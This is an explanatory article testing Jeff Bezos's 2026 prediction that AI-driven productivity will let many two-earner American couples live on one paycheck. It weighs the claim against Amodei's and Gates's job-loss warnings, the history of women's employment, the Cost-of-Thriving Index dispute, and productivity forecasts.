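# Bezos's prediction that AI will let families live on one paycheck, and the warnings of Amodei and Gates

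## What Bezos, Amodei and Gates said

In 2026 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, predicted several times that artificial intelligence (AI) will make the American economy so productive that many couples who now live on two incomes will choose to live on one. He expects so many people to leave work this way that employers will have trouble hiring. The more familiar forecast is that AI will take over tasks people are now paid to do, and many of them will lose their jobs. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned of this in May 2025. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, published a similar warning in August 2026.

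In both forecasts, some people who have jobs today no longer have them. The forecasts differ on whether they leave because one income has become enough for the family or because nobody will pay for what they do. Which happens depends on how fast output per hour grows, how much of the gain reaches pay, what families spend on housing and childcare, and what people do with extra money. A two-earner household is a couple in which both partners work for pay. Bezos uses the phrase without separating full-time from part-time jobs, but a family that gives up a part-time wage loses much less income.

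### Bezos's remarks, May to October 2026

Bezos made the earliest of these statements on 20 May, when Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him in Florida on the factory floor of his rocket company, Blue Origin. According to CNBC's (2026) transcript, Sorkin brought up a commencement speech by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at which students booed every mention of AI. Bezos replied that people are afraid because smart people keep telling them AI will do away with radiologists and software engineers, and that those people are wrong. He compared a software engineer to somebody digging out a basement with a shovel who is about to get a bulldozer. He predicted that in a lot of couples with two incomes, "one of the people is going to drop out of the workforce", and said this is why there will be a labor shortage. He also expected food and housing construction to get cheaper.

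Bezos combined two separate arguments. His bulldozer analogy describes what happens to an engineer at work, but leaves open what happens to the other workers unless demand for their work grows a lot. His claim about households concerns what a family can buy, and would apply just as well to a couple whose own jobs AI never affects.

He repeated the household claim on 11 June, in an interview with David Faber in CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026). This time he spoke of "labor scarcity" and softened the claim a little, saying that "perhaps" one of two earners will decide not to be in the job market and that some people who work overtime will stop. He reasoned that people will need less money to afford the things they buy. When Faber asked whether everybody would share in the rewards, Bezos said they "can't help but be shared" and cited the plow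 and penicillin.

That same week, Bezos gave The Wall Street Journal a version with numbers. According to The Independent's *Jeff Bezos rejects fear that AI will take humans’ jobs* (2026), he said that AI would shrink the number of people needed by a factor of ten and create "more than 10x" as many opportunities. If each project needs a tenth of the people, employment grows only if the number of projects rises more than tenfold. Bezos was therefore conceding that existing jobs will need fewer people, and betting that new projects will more than make up for it.

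On 17 June he made the argument at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, where he told David Limp, Blue Origin's chief executive, that "AI is going to create a labor shortage". Two reports of the talk give different reasons for the shortage. Gioino's *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’* (2026) attributes it to rising demand for human effort, because people have "endless" things they want to do and AI will lower the barriers that stop them. The Washington Examiner's *Bezos says AI will create labor shortages, not unemployment* (2026) gives his earlier reason, that some second earners will be able to afford to quit. The two explanations are compatible, since a shortage could come from higher demand for workers, a smaller supply of them, or both.

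The most widely quoted version of Bezos's prediction comes from an interview with Bret Baier, again on a Blue Origin factory floor, that Fox News published and broadcast on 7 October. "You're not going to need to have a two-earner household," Bezos said, as quoted by Fore (2026) in *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households*. He said couples who want two incomes can keep them, while one partner in other couples might stop working. Some people, he said, will find they can support a family on three days of work a week, and people who don't want to work two jobs won't have to. He expects this to make it "difficult to hire people". The three-day week was the main addition to what he had said in the spring. Mullick (2026) pointed out in *Jeff Bezos says AI could enable three-day workweeks* that Bezos gave no date for any of this and did not explain how higher productivity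 would raise household incomes.

### The Fortune article and the two warnings

Liverance (2026) noted in *Jeff Bezos Says Families Won't Need Two Paychecks in the AI Era* that the Fox clip was circulating again by early November. On 12 November, Fortune published *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck* (Murray-Sterzel, 2026), which compared today's AI skeptics with the critics who dismissed the iPhone in 2007, then presented Bezos's October remarks alongside the warnings from Amodei and Gates.

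The three men made their statements at different times and were not debating one another that month. Bezos's prediction was nearly six months old by then. Amodei's warning dated from May 2025, a year before Bezos's first interview on the subject, and Gates had published his six weeks before the Fox broadcast, so neither man was answering the broadcast. If any of them was replying to the others, it was Bezos, who spent much of his May and June interviews on the "smart people" who tell the public to be pessimistic. Faber did mention a new piece by Amodei to him on 11 June, but the question was about government safeguards, and Bezos's answer was about regulation.

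Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, and that AI companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" the prospect. According to Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026), he was describing AI's effect on jobs differently by 5 May 2026, two weeks before Bezos spoke to Sorkin. So the November comparison matched Bezos's latest statement with Amodei's most drastic one.

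Gates published his warning, an essay of nearly 6,000 words, on 26 August 2026. He expects AI to disrupt both white-collar and blue-collar work. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reported that he thinks this will be one of the most turbulent periods in human history even if things go well. According to TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026), he believes no one has a credible plan for managing the disruption, and he would reserve some jobs for humans even where AI can do them better and more cheaply.

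Gates's long-term outlook is much closer to Bezos's than his warnings suggest. He has floated a two-day workweek, shorter than the one Bezos talks about, and in an essay republished as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (Gates, 2026), he wrote that AI will make everyone's lives better if people make the right choices. He worries about the years in between. Amodei's forecast also differs from Bezos's because it has numbers and a deadline, so by the middle of 2030 anyone will be able to check whether it came true. Bezos's prediction can't be checked this way because he doesn't say how many second earners will leave work or when.

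### The argument in five steps

Bezos did not lay his case out as a chain of reasoning in these interviews, but there is one in them:

1. AI raises productivity, by a lot.
2. Families can then afford more on less money. Bezos puts most of the weight on falling prices, for food and housing construction among other things.
3. One income becomes enough for many couples who now rely on two.
4. Some second earners leave paid work because they prefer to. Others drop overtime, a second job or a couple of days a week.
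5. Employers run short of staff.

Each step in Bezos's prediction can hold while the next one fails. AI could raise output enormously without making a family's bills easier to pay, and a family that could manage on one income might still prefer two and a bigger house. Bezos has said most about the first step, where he knows the technology, and least about how the gains would reach household budgets. His claim that people will leave work by choice depends on the earlier steps. If bills don't become easier to pay, people might still leave work, but it would be hard to say they chose to.

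He told Sorkin that prices will fall "assuming we let this technology play out" and governments don't hamper it by regulating too early. But in June he told Faber that he was glad there were engineering standards for bridges and safety tests for drugs, and that similar rules might well apply to AI tools at some point, as long as they govern particular uses. He compared AI tools to knives, which a sensible government doesn't ban just because someone occasionally misuses one.

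Bezos was less explicit about the other condition, faster building permits. Earlier in the May interview, he had blamed high rents on governments that encourage demand for housing while zoning and permit rules hold back supply. If he is right, cheaper construction won't do much for rents until those rules let builders build more. When the conversation reached falling prices, Sorkin asked, "But is there a transition cost?" Bezos went on to talk about building permits. He said AI should be able to approve or reject an application in ten seconds, while builders now wait months or years. Sorkin then turned to layoffs, and the transition cost did not come up again.

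This was live television, with two people talking over each other, and Bezos may have been finishing his thought about housing. But Gates's essay is about this question, and Bezos doesn't answer it anywhere in the CNBC transcript. He came closest when Faber asked how many years the new wave of invention would take. Bezos said it would happen "piece by piece", not suddenly, with very significant progress in about ten years. He was talking about engineering, though, and ten years is a long time for somebody who loses a job in the first year. When Sorkin mentioned a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody), Bezos said he would rather stop taxing nurses who earn $75,000.

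### Bezos's stake in AI

Bezos has invested heavily in AI. He is co-chief executive of Prometheus, a startup with about 150 employees that is building what he calls an "artificial general engineer," software to help people design and manufacture physical things such as jet engines, chips and batteries. In June the company was closing a $12 billion funding round at a valuation of roughly $41 billion. Bezos put money into that round and had supplied much of the previous one, and he told CNBC that he spends most of his time on Prometheus. The company has also held talks about a $100 billion fund to buy manufacturing businesses and use AI in them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by The Independent.

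Bezos is also executive chairman of Amazon, which plans more than $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centers. Amazon has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since late 2025, which Bezos attributes to over-hiring during the pandemic. Blue Origin, which hopes to put data centers in orbit, reportedly raised $10 billion in its latest round at a valuation of $140 billion. Fore puts Bezos's fortune at $365 billion.

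All three companies stand to gain if businesses adopt AI quickly and governments regulate it late. That is a reason to check each step of Bezos's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, since someone who sincerely believed the forecast would invest the same way. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, yet his forecast was gloomy.

### Productivity, pay and labor supply in a small example

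Four economic terms are enough to state the disagreement, and a toy economy is the easiest way to see how they relate. Suppose there are five couples, and all ten people work 40 hours a week. They make a single product, a basket with a bit of everything a household buys. Each hour of work produces one basket, which sells for $50, and the worker earns $30.

*Productivity* is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation, which in this example is one basket an hour. *Real pay* is wages and benefits adjusted for prices, so when it rises, a worker can buy more. An hour's pay currently buys six-tenths of a basket, and a couple with two full-time earners can buy 48 baskets a week. *Labor share* is the part of national income that goes to employees as wages and benefits. The ten workers produce $20,000 worth of baskets a week and earn $12,000 of it, so the labor share is 60%. The owners of the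 business keep the rest.

Now let AI double productivity to two baskets an hour. If everybody goes on working the same hours and all the baskets sell, here are three of the things that could happen:

| | Hourly pay | Price of a basket | Labor share | Baskets one full-time earner can buy in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30 | $50 | 60% | 24 |
| Pay doubles | $60 | $50 | 60% | 48 |
| Prices halve | $30 | $25 | 60% | 48 |
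| Owners keep the gain | $30 | $50 | 30% | 24 |

If pay doubles or prices halve, one earner can buy what two could buy before, and Bezos's third step follows. He mostly has falling prices in mind. But if the owners keep the gain, no couple can give up an income without becoming poorer, even though productivity has doubled as he predicts. For real families, rent and childcare also may not get cheaper as fast as everything else, which the toy economy leaves out.

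*Labor supply* is the number of hours people are willing to work at a given pay. If prices halve and one partner in every couple quits, it drops from 400 hours a week to 200. Those 200 hours now produce 400 baskets, as many as all ten people made before. Employers would face a labor shortage, meaning more vacancies than people willing to fill them at current pay, only if customers wanted more than 400 baskets. Bezos's fifth step therefore depends on his claim in Paris that human wants are endless, as well as his claim about second earners.

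The outcome also depends on who acts first. If customers still want 400 baskets and employers act before the couples do, the employers can lay off half their staff, and the same 200 hours disappear without the couples having chosen it. The layoffs would not fall on exactly one partner in each couple, so some households would keep both incomes and others would lose both.

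## Why most American couples with children have two earners

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses more than doubled between 1975 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but one-earner families became much rarer over the same period. This suggests that higher productivity alone is not enough to let couples drop a paycheck.

Murray-Sterzel mentioned this trend in the November Fortune article, using figures that the Pew Research Center had published on 16 June 2026. Minkin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *For Working Parents, the Boundary Between Work and Family Is Often Blurred*, took data from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey and sorted different-sex couples with children under 18 by how much each parent works. The history is in their chapter *How family work arrangements have changed over time*:

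| Work arrangement | 1975 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents work full-time | 31% | 52% |
| Father full-time, mother part-time | 18% | 15% |
| Father full-time, mother has no paid job | 42% | 23% |
| Any other arrangement | 9% | 10% |

In 2015, both parents worked full-time, meaning 35 hours a week or more, in 46% of couples with children. That share is now at a record high, according to Axios' *Mom and dad are both breadwinners in most families for first time* (2026). Figures from before 2010 cover only married couples, while those from 2010 on also include unmarried couples who live together.

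Counting mothers who worked part-time, at least 49% of couples with children already had two earners in 1975, compared with at least 67% in 2025. The bigger change is in how many mothers work full-time, so a family that gives up its second paycheck today is more likely to be giving up a full-time one. And 14% of working parents have no partner, so they have no second paycheck to give up.

Pew did not split the couples by income, but it did split them by the mother's education, which is a rough stand-in. The best-educated couples are the least likely to live on one income, though they would be the most likely if couples did so whenever they could afford to. Among mothers with a postgraduate degree, 69% are in couples where both parents work full-time, and 11% stay home while the father works full-time. The figures are 56% and 21% for mothers with a bachelor's degree, and 43% and 30% for those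 with less education. A lawyer who quits gives up much more income than a cashier does, and childcare can take up much of a cashier's wage.

The gap by mothers' education has also widened since 2000. The share in couples with two full-time jobs rose by ten percentage points among mothers with postgraduate degrees and fell by three among those without a bachelor's degree. Differences by race are smaller. Among Black mothers, the share was already 64% in 2000. It was 60% in 2025, compared with 54% for White, 52% for Asian and 44% for Hispanic mothers.

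Many parents seem to want some of what Bezos predicts. Pew surveyed 2,242 working parents in March 2026, and 60% of those with full-time jobs thought they spent too little time with their children. Among parents in couples with two full-time jobs, 83% said the arrangement had helped the family's finances, but only 49% said it had been good for the children. Among working fathers with a partner at home, 85% thought the arrangement was good for the children, while 19% thought it had helped the family's finances and 41% thought it had hurt them. Pew surveyed only parents with jobs, so the results leave out the views of mothers at home, and these questions didn't cover whether parents would quit if they could afford to.

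### Better jobs and changed expectations

Economists disagree about why so many mothers took paid jobs, and the reason matters for Bezos's forecast. If they took them because one wage no longer covered the bills, cheaper goods or better pay should let some of them stop working. But a richer family may well keep two earners if mothers went to work because jobs had improved and they wanted them.

Claudia Goldin, a Harvard economist who won the Nobel prize in 2023, has done the best-known work on this history. *The Quiet Revolution that Transformed Women's Employment, Education, and Family* (Goldin, 2006) starts in the late nineteenth century, when women nearly always stopped working once they married. The jobs open to them were often dirty and dangerous, the hours were long, and people looked down on wives who worked. Most of the wives who did work were poor and had little schooling, and they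 tended to stop once their families had enough money. This income effect, the tendency to work less when richer, was then much stronger than the substitution effect, the tendency to work more when hourly pay rises.

Bezos expects the second earner to stop working once one paycheck is enough, much as a working wife would have in 1910. Goldin argues that wives gradually became less likely to do this. Offices began hiring large numbers of clerks, and the share of working women in clerical jobs rose from 6% in 1900 to 23% in 1930. High schools produced the graduates to fill those jobs. In the early 1940s most employers dropped their "marriage bars", rules against employing married women, and part-time work later became easier to find. Between 1930 and 1950, the share of married women aged 35 to 44 who were in the labor force rose from about 10% to 25%. As husbands got used to their wives working,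 a raise for the husband did less to keep his wife at home.

Goldin dates the "quiet revolution" from the late 1970s. Young women began planning before marriage for decades of work, choosing their education accordingly, and seeing a career as part of who they were. Her evidence includes a survey, begun in 1968, that asked women aged 14 to 24 what they expected to be doing at 35. In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Goldin explains that the first group answered as if they would lead their mothers' lives, and far more of them worked than had expected to. Later groups guessed about right. She also finds sharp breaks at about the same time in roughly ten other data series, including college majors, age at first marriage and women's earnings relative to men's.

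So many breaks at once suggest that something real happened, but the timing alone can't identify the cause. Goldin gives a good deal of credit to the contraceptive pill, which she called a "critical innovation" in her Nobel lecture, according to Harvard Gazette's *Goldin accepts Nobel during ceremony in Stockholm* (2023). In 2002, she and Lawrence Katz tested this by comparing states that gave young unmarried women access to the pill at different times. They found that earlier access was associated with later marriage and more women in professions such as law and medicine. Caitlin Myers reexamined the question in 2017 and concluded that legal abortion did much more than the pill to let women delay marriage and children. Either way, control over when to have children made it worthwhile for women to start long professional training.

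### Husbands' pay

The rival explanation is that men's pay stagnated and wives went to work to make up the difference. It fits the national averages very well. In the 1960s, husbands' real earnings grew 32% and the share of the year the average wife worked rose by about 12 percentage points. Over the next two decades, husbands' earnings grew by less than 5% a decade, and wives' employment rose slightly faster than before.

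Employment rose less among the wives of the lowest-paid men than among wives overall, which suggests that husbands' falling pay was not the main reason more wives took jobs. *Wage Inequality and Family Labor Supply* (Juhn and Murphy, 1997) ranked husbands by hourly wage and tracked their wives' work from 1969 to 1989. In the bottom fifth, husbands' annual earnings fell by about 29% after inflation, and their wives' employment rate rose by 16 percentage points, compared with 27 for all wives. Wives of men with middling or high wages added roughly 600 hours of work a year, twice as many as the wives of the lowest-paid men.

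The timing also doesn't fit the idea that wives took jobs because their husbands' pay fell. Employment among wives in the bottom fifth grew more slowly after 1969, when their husbands' pay was falling, while growth sped up among wives in the top fifth. Juhn and Murphy estimated that the husbands' losses explain less than 3 of the 16 points even for the poorest group.

This is strong evidence against lost pay as the main cause, at least for those two decades, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative. By the same estimates, women's own higher wages account for only 6% to 7% of the overall rise, though Juhn and Murphy suspected that this understates how much women's opportunities had improved. Most of the change came from wives becoming more willing to work at any given wage, which fits Goldin's explanation based on expectations but doesn't prove it.

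Men's pay also didn't stagnate for the whole fifty years. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Young Men's Earnings over the Long Run* (2026), Scott Winship finds that the median earnings of men in their late twenties fell from 1973 to 1989 and have risen since. The change over the full period depends on how inflation is measured. With a standard price index, his estimates for 1973 to 2024 range from a slight fall to a modest rise. With his own index, which shows less inflation, earnings rose 24%. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2025) estimates that median hourly wages for workers of both sexes grew 33% between 1973 and 2023. So the latest rise in the share of couples with two full-time jobs, from 46% to 52% in ten years, came well after the long decline in young men's pay had ended.

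Winship thinks growing affluence is the main reason more women work, which is close to the opposite of the effect Bezos expects. He also thinks affluence has let some men work less, which is consistent with Bezos's view.

### The Two-Income Trap

A couple might also need two paychecks because other couples have two. One version of this idea is that women's entry into the job market pushed men's wages down. In *The Effects of Rising Female Labor Supply on Male Wages*, Juhn and Kim found little sign in state-level data that this happened in the 1980s.

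The better-known version comes from *The Two-Income Trap* (2003), in which Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, and her daughter Amelia Warren Tyagi argued that two-income parents had bid against one another for homes near good schools. The second paycheck went to the mortgage, health insurance, childcare, a second car and taxes. They calculated that after paying these fixed bills, a typical two-earner family had less left over than a one-earner family did in the early 1970s. It was also more vulnerable, because it had no parent at home who could take a job if the other one lost theirs.

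The law professor Todd Zywicki, a critic of the book, pointed out that in its own example the family's tax bill had grown far more than its mortgage. That would make taxes on the second income a bigger part of the squeeze than any bidding war. The theory also explains why couples can't easily go back to one income better than it explains why mothers took jobs in the first place, because some families must already have had two incomes for the bidding to start.

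Bezos, however, expects families to go back to one earner, and Warren and Tyagi's argument somewhat weakens his prediction even if they got the amounts wrong. Businesses can always make more of the baskets in the toy economy, but the number of houses near a given school is limited. If AI makes every couple richer and half of them keep both jobs, that half can outbid the others for those houses. Whether one income is enough will therefore depend partly on how many other couples keep both jobs.

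### Could one income buy more in 1985?

Oren Cass, the chief economist of the think tank American Compass, believes that a single wage went further a generation ago. He invented the Cost-of-Thriving Index to show this, and revised it in American Compass' *Tracking the catastrophic erosion of middle-class life in America* (2023). The index is the number of weeks a typical man must work to pay a year's main bills for a family of four. Cass calculates it by dividing the total cost of five items by the median weekly pay of men aged 25 or over who work full-time.

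The five things are groceries, rent on a three-bedroom home in Raleigh, North Carolina (where rents are close to the national median), a family health insurance premium, running one car, and savings for two children's college. In 1985 they cost $17,586 and the man earned $443 a week, so he needed 39.7 weeks of work to pay for them. By 2022 they cost $75,732 and he earned $1,219 a week, so he needed 62.1 weeks, ten more than there are in a year. For men with only a high-school education, the index rose from 43 weeks to 80. The health insurance premium rose from $2,152 to $22,463, which accounts for over a third of the increase in the total cost.

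Winship and Horpedahl (2023), in *The Cost of Thriving Has Fallen*, checked each item in the index. Health insurance was again the largest item. Cass had counted the whole premium as a family expense, including the part an employer pays, without counting that part as income. Fixing this brought the 2022 figure down to $9,684 and accounts for about half of what they cut from that year's budget. They also added federal taxes, which Cass had left out. A sole breadwinner on the median male wage paid 9% of his earnings in federal income tax in 1985. In 2022 he instead received a small payment because of the child tax credit.

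Their other big change was to allow for quality. They took the food, transport and medical care of 2022 and worked out what these would have cost at 1985 prices, which makes the 1985 budget more expensive. The results, in weeks of work, depend heavily on which of these changes one accepts:

| Version of the index | 1985 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cass's original | 39.7 | 62.1 |
| Costs corrected | 31.4 | 41.7 |
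| Costs corrected, federal taxes added | 39.9 | 44.8 |
| Also adjusted for quality | 46.4 | 44.8 |
| Also counting women and younger full-time workers | 56.2 | 48.7 |

Winship and Horpedahl prefer not to use the index because its five items cover just over half of what households buy, and the prices of the rest have risen much more slowly. They use the conventional method, dividing pay by a broad price index, and find that the median man's earnings rose 19% before taxes and 34% after taxes from 1985 to 2022. With the Consumer Price Index, which they consider less accurate, the pretax rise is 1%.

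Cass had been arguing with Winship about this since 2020. Don Boudreaux complained in *On Oren Cass’s Response to (Some of) His Critics* (2020) that Cass's first written reply had ignored Winship's long critique on Twitter. Cass gave a fuller defense at the American Enterprise Institute, Winship's think tank, and American Compass published his remarks. He spoke before the 2023 recalculation, so he didn't address all of its corrections, but he did address quality.

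Cass used the minivan as an example. Between 1996 and 2018, the official price index for new cars hardly moved because statisticians judged that cars had improved as much as their prices had risen. But the sticker price of the cheapest Dodge Caravan rose by about $8,000, and a family could no longer buy the 1996 model new. Cass agreed that material living standards have risen, but said that asking whether a man can support a family at the standard of 1969 makes about as much sense as asking it about 1769. He wanted to measure whether one wage can buy a middle-class life as people live it now.

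Cass is right that adjusting for quality changes the question. Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticizes both sides in *On the Cost of Thriving Index*, makes the same point against Winship and Horpedahl. But this defense doesn't justify counting insurance premiums twice or leaving out taxes. The third row of the table is probably the fairest, since it keeps Cass's idea and corrects his calculations. In that row, the cost of supporting a family rises from 40 weeks of work to 45. Families are still squeezed, though much less than he reported, with seven weeks' pay left for clothes, furniture, phones, holidays and everything else outside the five items.

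The dispute continued in November 2025, when Ma (2025), in *Wall Street strategist explains today’s political rage with a poverty line*, reported on an essay by the strategist Michael Green. Green wanted to set the American poverty line at $140,000, largely because of the cost of housing, childcare and health care. Reason's *The Poverty Line Isn't a Vibe* (2025) objected that Green relied on Cass's index and therefore also left out taxes and family subsidies. Horpedahl (2026), in *Are Americans Thriving Under Trump?*, has since updated the index using Cass's own method and got 65 weeks for 2025. He notes that the median man's earnings rose about 4% after inflation over the same three years.

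### What fifty years of growth mean for Bezos

Neither side's account of the past supports Bezos's prediction. If Cass is right, one paycheck became less able to support a family even though productivity grew enormously. Winship and Horpedahl argue that one paycheck buys more than it did in 1985, but even if they are right, more couples now have two full-time jobs.

Part of the reason is that the typical worker's pay grew more slowly than output per hour, as Cass stressed in an American Compass reply to a later paper by Winship. Doubling productivity therefore didn't double what families could buy. But their buying power did grow by most measures, and on the whole couples did not use it to work less. A couple in the toy economy could also keep both jobs after prices halve, and buy 96 baskets a week instead of 48. Most American couples who had a smaller version of that choice seem to have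 preferred to buy more.

Cass's idea of a moving standard suggests one reason. If a middle-class life means having what most families around you have, it gets more expensive as they get richer. A couple in 1975 who predicted falling prices, as Bezos does now, would have been right about televisions, but a middle-class life could still have become more expensive.

The past half-century is still an imperfect test of Bezos's idea, because one-time social changes also pushed mothers toward paid work while productivity was rising. Women gained entry to professions that had mostly excluded them, and they could plan their families for the first time. Without such changes, rising incomes might have led more second earners to leave paid work. Bezos is also predicting much faster growth than any in this period, and couples may respond differently to a very large gain than to a slow one.

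Wives of highly educated, high-income men have behaved roughly as Bezos expects. Growth in women's employment slowed in the early 1990s, and in *Slowing Women's Labor Force Participation* Stefania Albanesi and María José Prados trace the slowdown mainly to these women. Their husbands' earnings had grown dramatically, far more than the typical husband's, and Albanesi and Prados argue that this led the wives to work less.

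## How much productivity growth one paycheck would require

Most couples would need a large raise to give up one paycheck without cutting their spending. The size of that raise depends mainly on the second earner's share of the family's income.

### The size of the raise

Let s be the second earner's share of family income. If that person quits, the other earner, who made 1 − s of the income, needs real pay to rise by s/(1 − s) to make up the loss. Suppose a couple makes $120,000 a year. If they earn $80,000 and $40,000, s is one third, and the higher earner's pay has to rise by 50%, to $120,000. If they earn $60,000 each, s is one half, and the remaining earner's pay has to double. As in the toy economy, the rise in real pay can come from falling prices as well as bigger paychecks.

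The same calculation applies to Bezos's three-day week. A sole earner who goes from five days to three needs hourly pay five-thirds as high, or 67% more, to take home the same amount. A couple with equal full-time pay who went from two jobs to one three-day job would need hourly pay 3.3 times as high (2 × 5/3).

If pay rises exactly as fast as productivity, a 50% raise would take about 20 years of compound growth at 2.1% a year, the latest official rate of productivity growth when Fortune published its comparison.

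| Change in the household | Rise in hourly pay needed | Years at 2.1% growth | Years at 4% growth | Growth needed to get there in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second earner with a third of the income quits | 50% | 20 | 10 | 4.1% |
| Sole earner goes from five days to three | 67% | 25 | 13 | 5.2% |
| Second earner with half of the income quits | 100% | 33 | 18 | 7.2% |
| Second earner with half of the income quits and the other goes to three days | 233% | 58 | 31 | 12.8% |

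These waits apply to a family that never spends more than it does today. The equal earners in the table would still be living on a 2026 budget in 2059, when two-earner couples would have twice their income. If spending grew by even 1% a year in the meantime, the equal earners would wait 64 years instead of 33, and the couple who need a 50% raise would wait 37 instead of 20.

### Taxes, childcare and lost benefits

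The formula uses pay before tax and leaves out the second job's expenses and benefits. A family that gives up a paycheck loses the take-home pay, minus the work expenses that stop, plus the cost of replacing any benefits.

For parents of small children, the expenses of a second job can matter a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that two full-time earners make $60,000 each and keep $45,000 each after tax. They spend $12,000 a year on childcare and $3,000 on the second commute, which leaves $75,000. At the same tax rate, one earner would need to make $100,000 to match that. The raise needed falls from 100% to 67%, and the wait at 2.1% growth falls from 33 years to 25. But a child who is in daycare now will have left home by then, so the savings on childcare help couples who can nearly afford to live on one paycheck today much more than couples who are waiting for productivity to grow.

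Losing the second earner's job benefits, however, raises the income growth required. Liverance worked through the budget of an example couple in their late fifties, Tom and Karen, who have no childcare bills and $2 million saved. Karen earns $90,000 as an HR director, and Tom nets $160,000 as a self-employed engineering consultant. By the simple formula, Tom's income would have to rise by 56% to replace hers.

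Karen's take-home pay is only $37,965, though. She puts $32,500 a year into her 401(k), a tax-deferred retirement account, and pays $12,650 in federal income tax (at the couple's 2026 rate of 22%) and $6,885 in payroll tax. If she quit, she would also need to buy health insurance until Medicare starts at 65, which Liverance prices at $117,014 over seven years, or about $16,700 a year. If Tom paid Karen's tax rates on whatever extra he earned, he would need roughly these raises:

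| What Tom replaces | Extra earnings needed | Raise |
|---|---|---|
| Karen's take-home pay | $54,000 | 34% |
| Take-home pay and retirement saving | $90,000 | 56% |
| Take-home pay, retirement saving and health insurance | $114,000 | 71% |

The true figures would differ somewhat, since self-employed people pay more payroll tax and can deduct their premiums. The table also leaves out her employer's 401(k) match and the $81,134 in Social Security that Liverance estimates Karen would give up.

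Liverance thinks Bezos is already right about the take-home pay, because this couple can live without it. But most couples don't have $2 million, and productivity growth would be too slow even for this one. Karen turns 67 in nine years, and by then growth of 2.1% a year would raise Tom's pay by about 21%.

### How fast productivity is growing

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026). It raised the estimate to 2.4% on 8 December (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). If pay grew at that rate, a 50% raise would take 17 years and a 100% raise would take 29.

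Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In the latest quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. If that rate lasted, a couple could replace a third of their income in under nine years. But the bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%, and an estimate that can change that much in a month is weak evidence about the next decade.

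AI probably explains only a small part of the recent improvement. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had little effect on overall productivity growth so far and that the pickup likely reflects things that happened before generative AI spread. They did most of their analysis by June. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI has contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

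Furman is still optimistic. He sorts companies into those that have lost productivity because they hired people to work out how to use AI, the majority that have hardly started, and perhaps 10% that have found large gains. He expects the rest to catch up, and thinks labor productivity growth could rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. He doesn't expect the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. At 2.5%, replacing a third of a family's income would take 16 years and replacing half would take 28.

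### Forecasts of AI's effect

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Much of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions that forecasters multiply together.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares three of the best-known forecasts of AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Output per hour usually grows faster, because workers also get more equipment. In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of the economy, that using it would pay off in 23% of those tasks, that it would cut costs there by 27%, and that labor accounts for 53.5% of the value. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of 0.66% over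 ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with higher inputs and got a gain ten times as large.

The newest of the three comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company. They assign no probabilities to their three scenarios.

| Forecast | Share of tasks AI can affect | Share of those where it is used | Cost saving on each | Points added to total factor productivity growth per year |
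|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 2.10 |

In the substantial scenario, the economy grows 5.4% in the year to January 2030, compared with 2% without AI. Very little of that growth comes from more workers, so output per worker would grow fast enough to meet even the 5.2% in the first table. In the extreme scenario, the economy is 40% bigger in 2030 than in mid-2026, and unemployment is 11.9% instead of 3.8%. Output per worker therefore rises by about half in three and a half years. If pay kept pace, a couple could give up a third of their income, but in this model the average wage rises far less than output.

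Most institutions expect something much smaller. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, an OECD paper, combines measured gains on tasks with each country's mix of industries and likely adoption by firms. It estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the most exposed countries. Productivity grew 1.5% a year before the pandemic, so the total would be 1.9% to 2.8% a year, and a 50% raise would take 15 to 22 years. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, modeled 65 American industries separately and found a gain of up to 0.9 points a year in total factor productivity. Slow progress in manual work could reduce the total gain, but they find that this effect is small as long as buyers can easily switch between products or workers and capital can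 move between industries.

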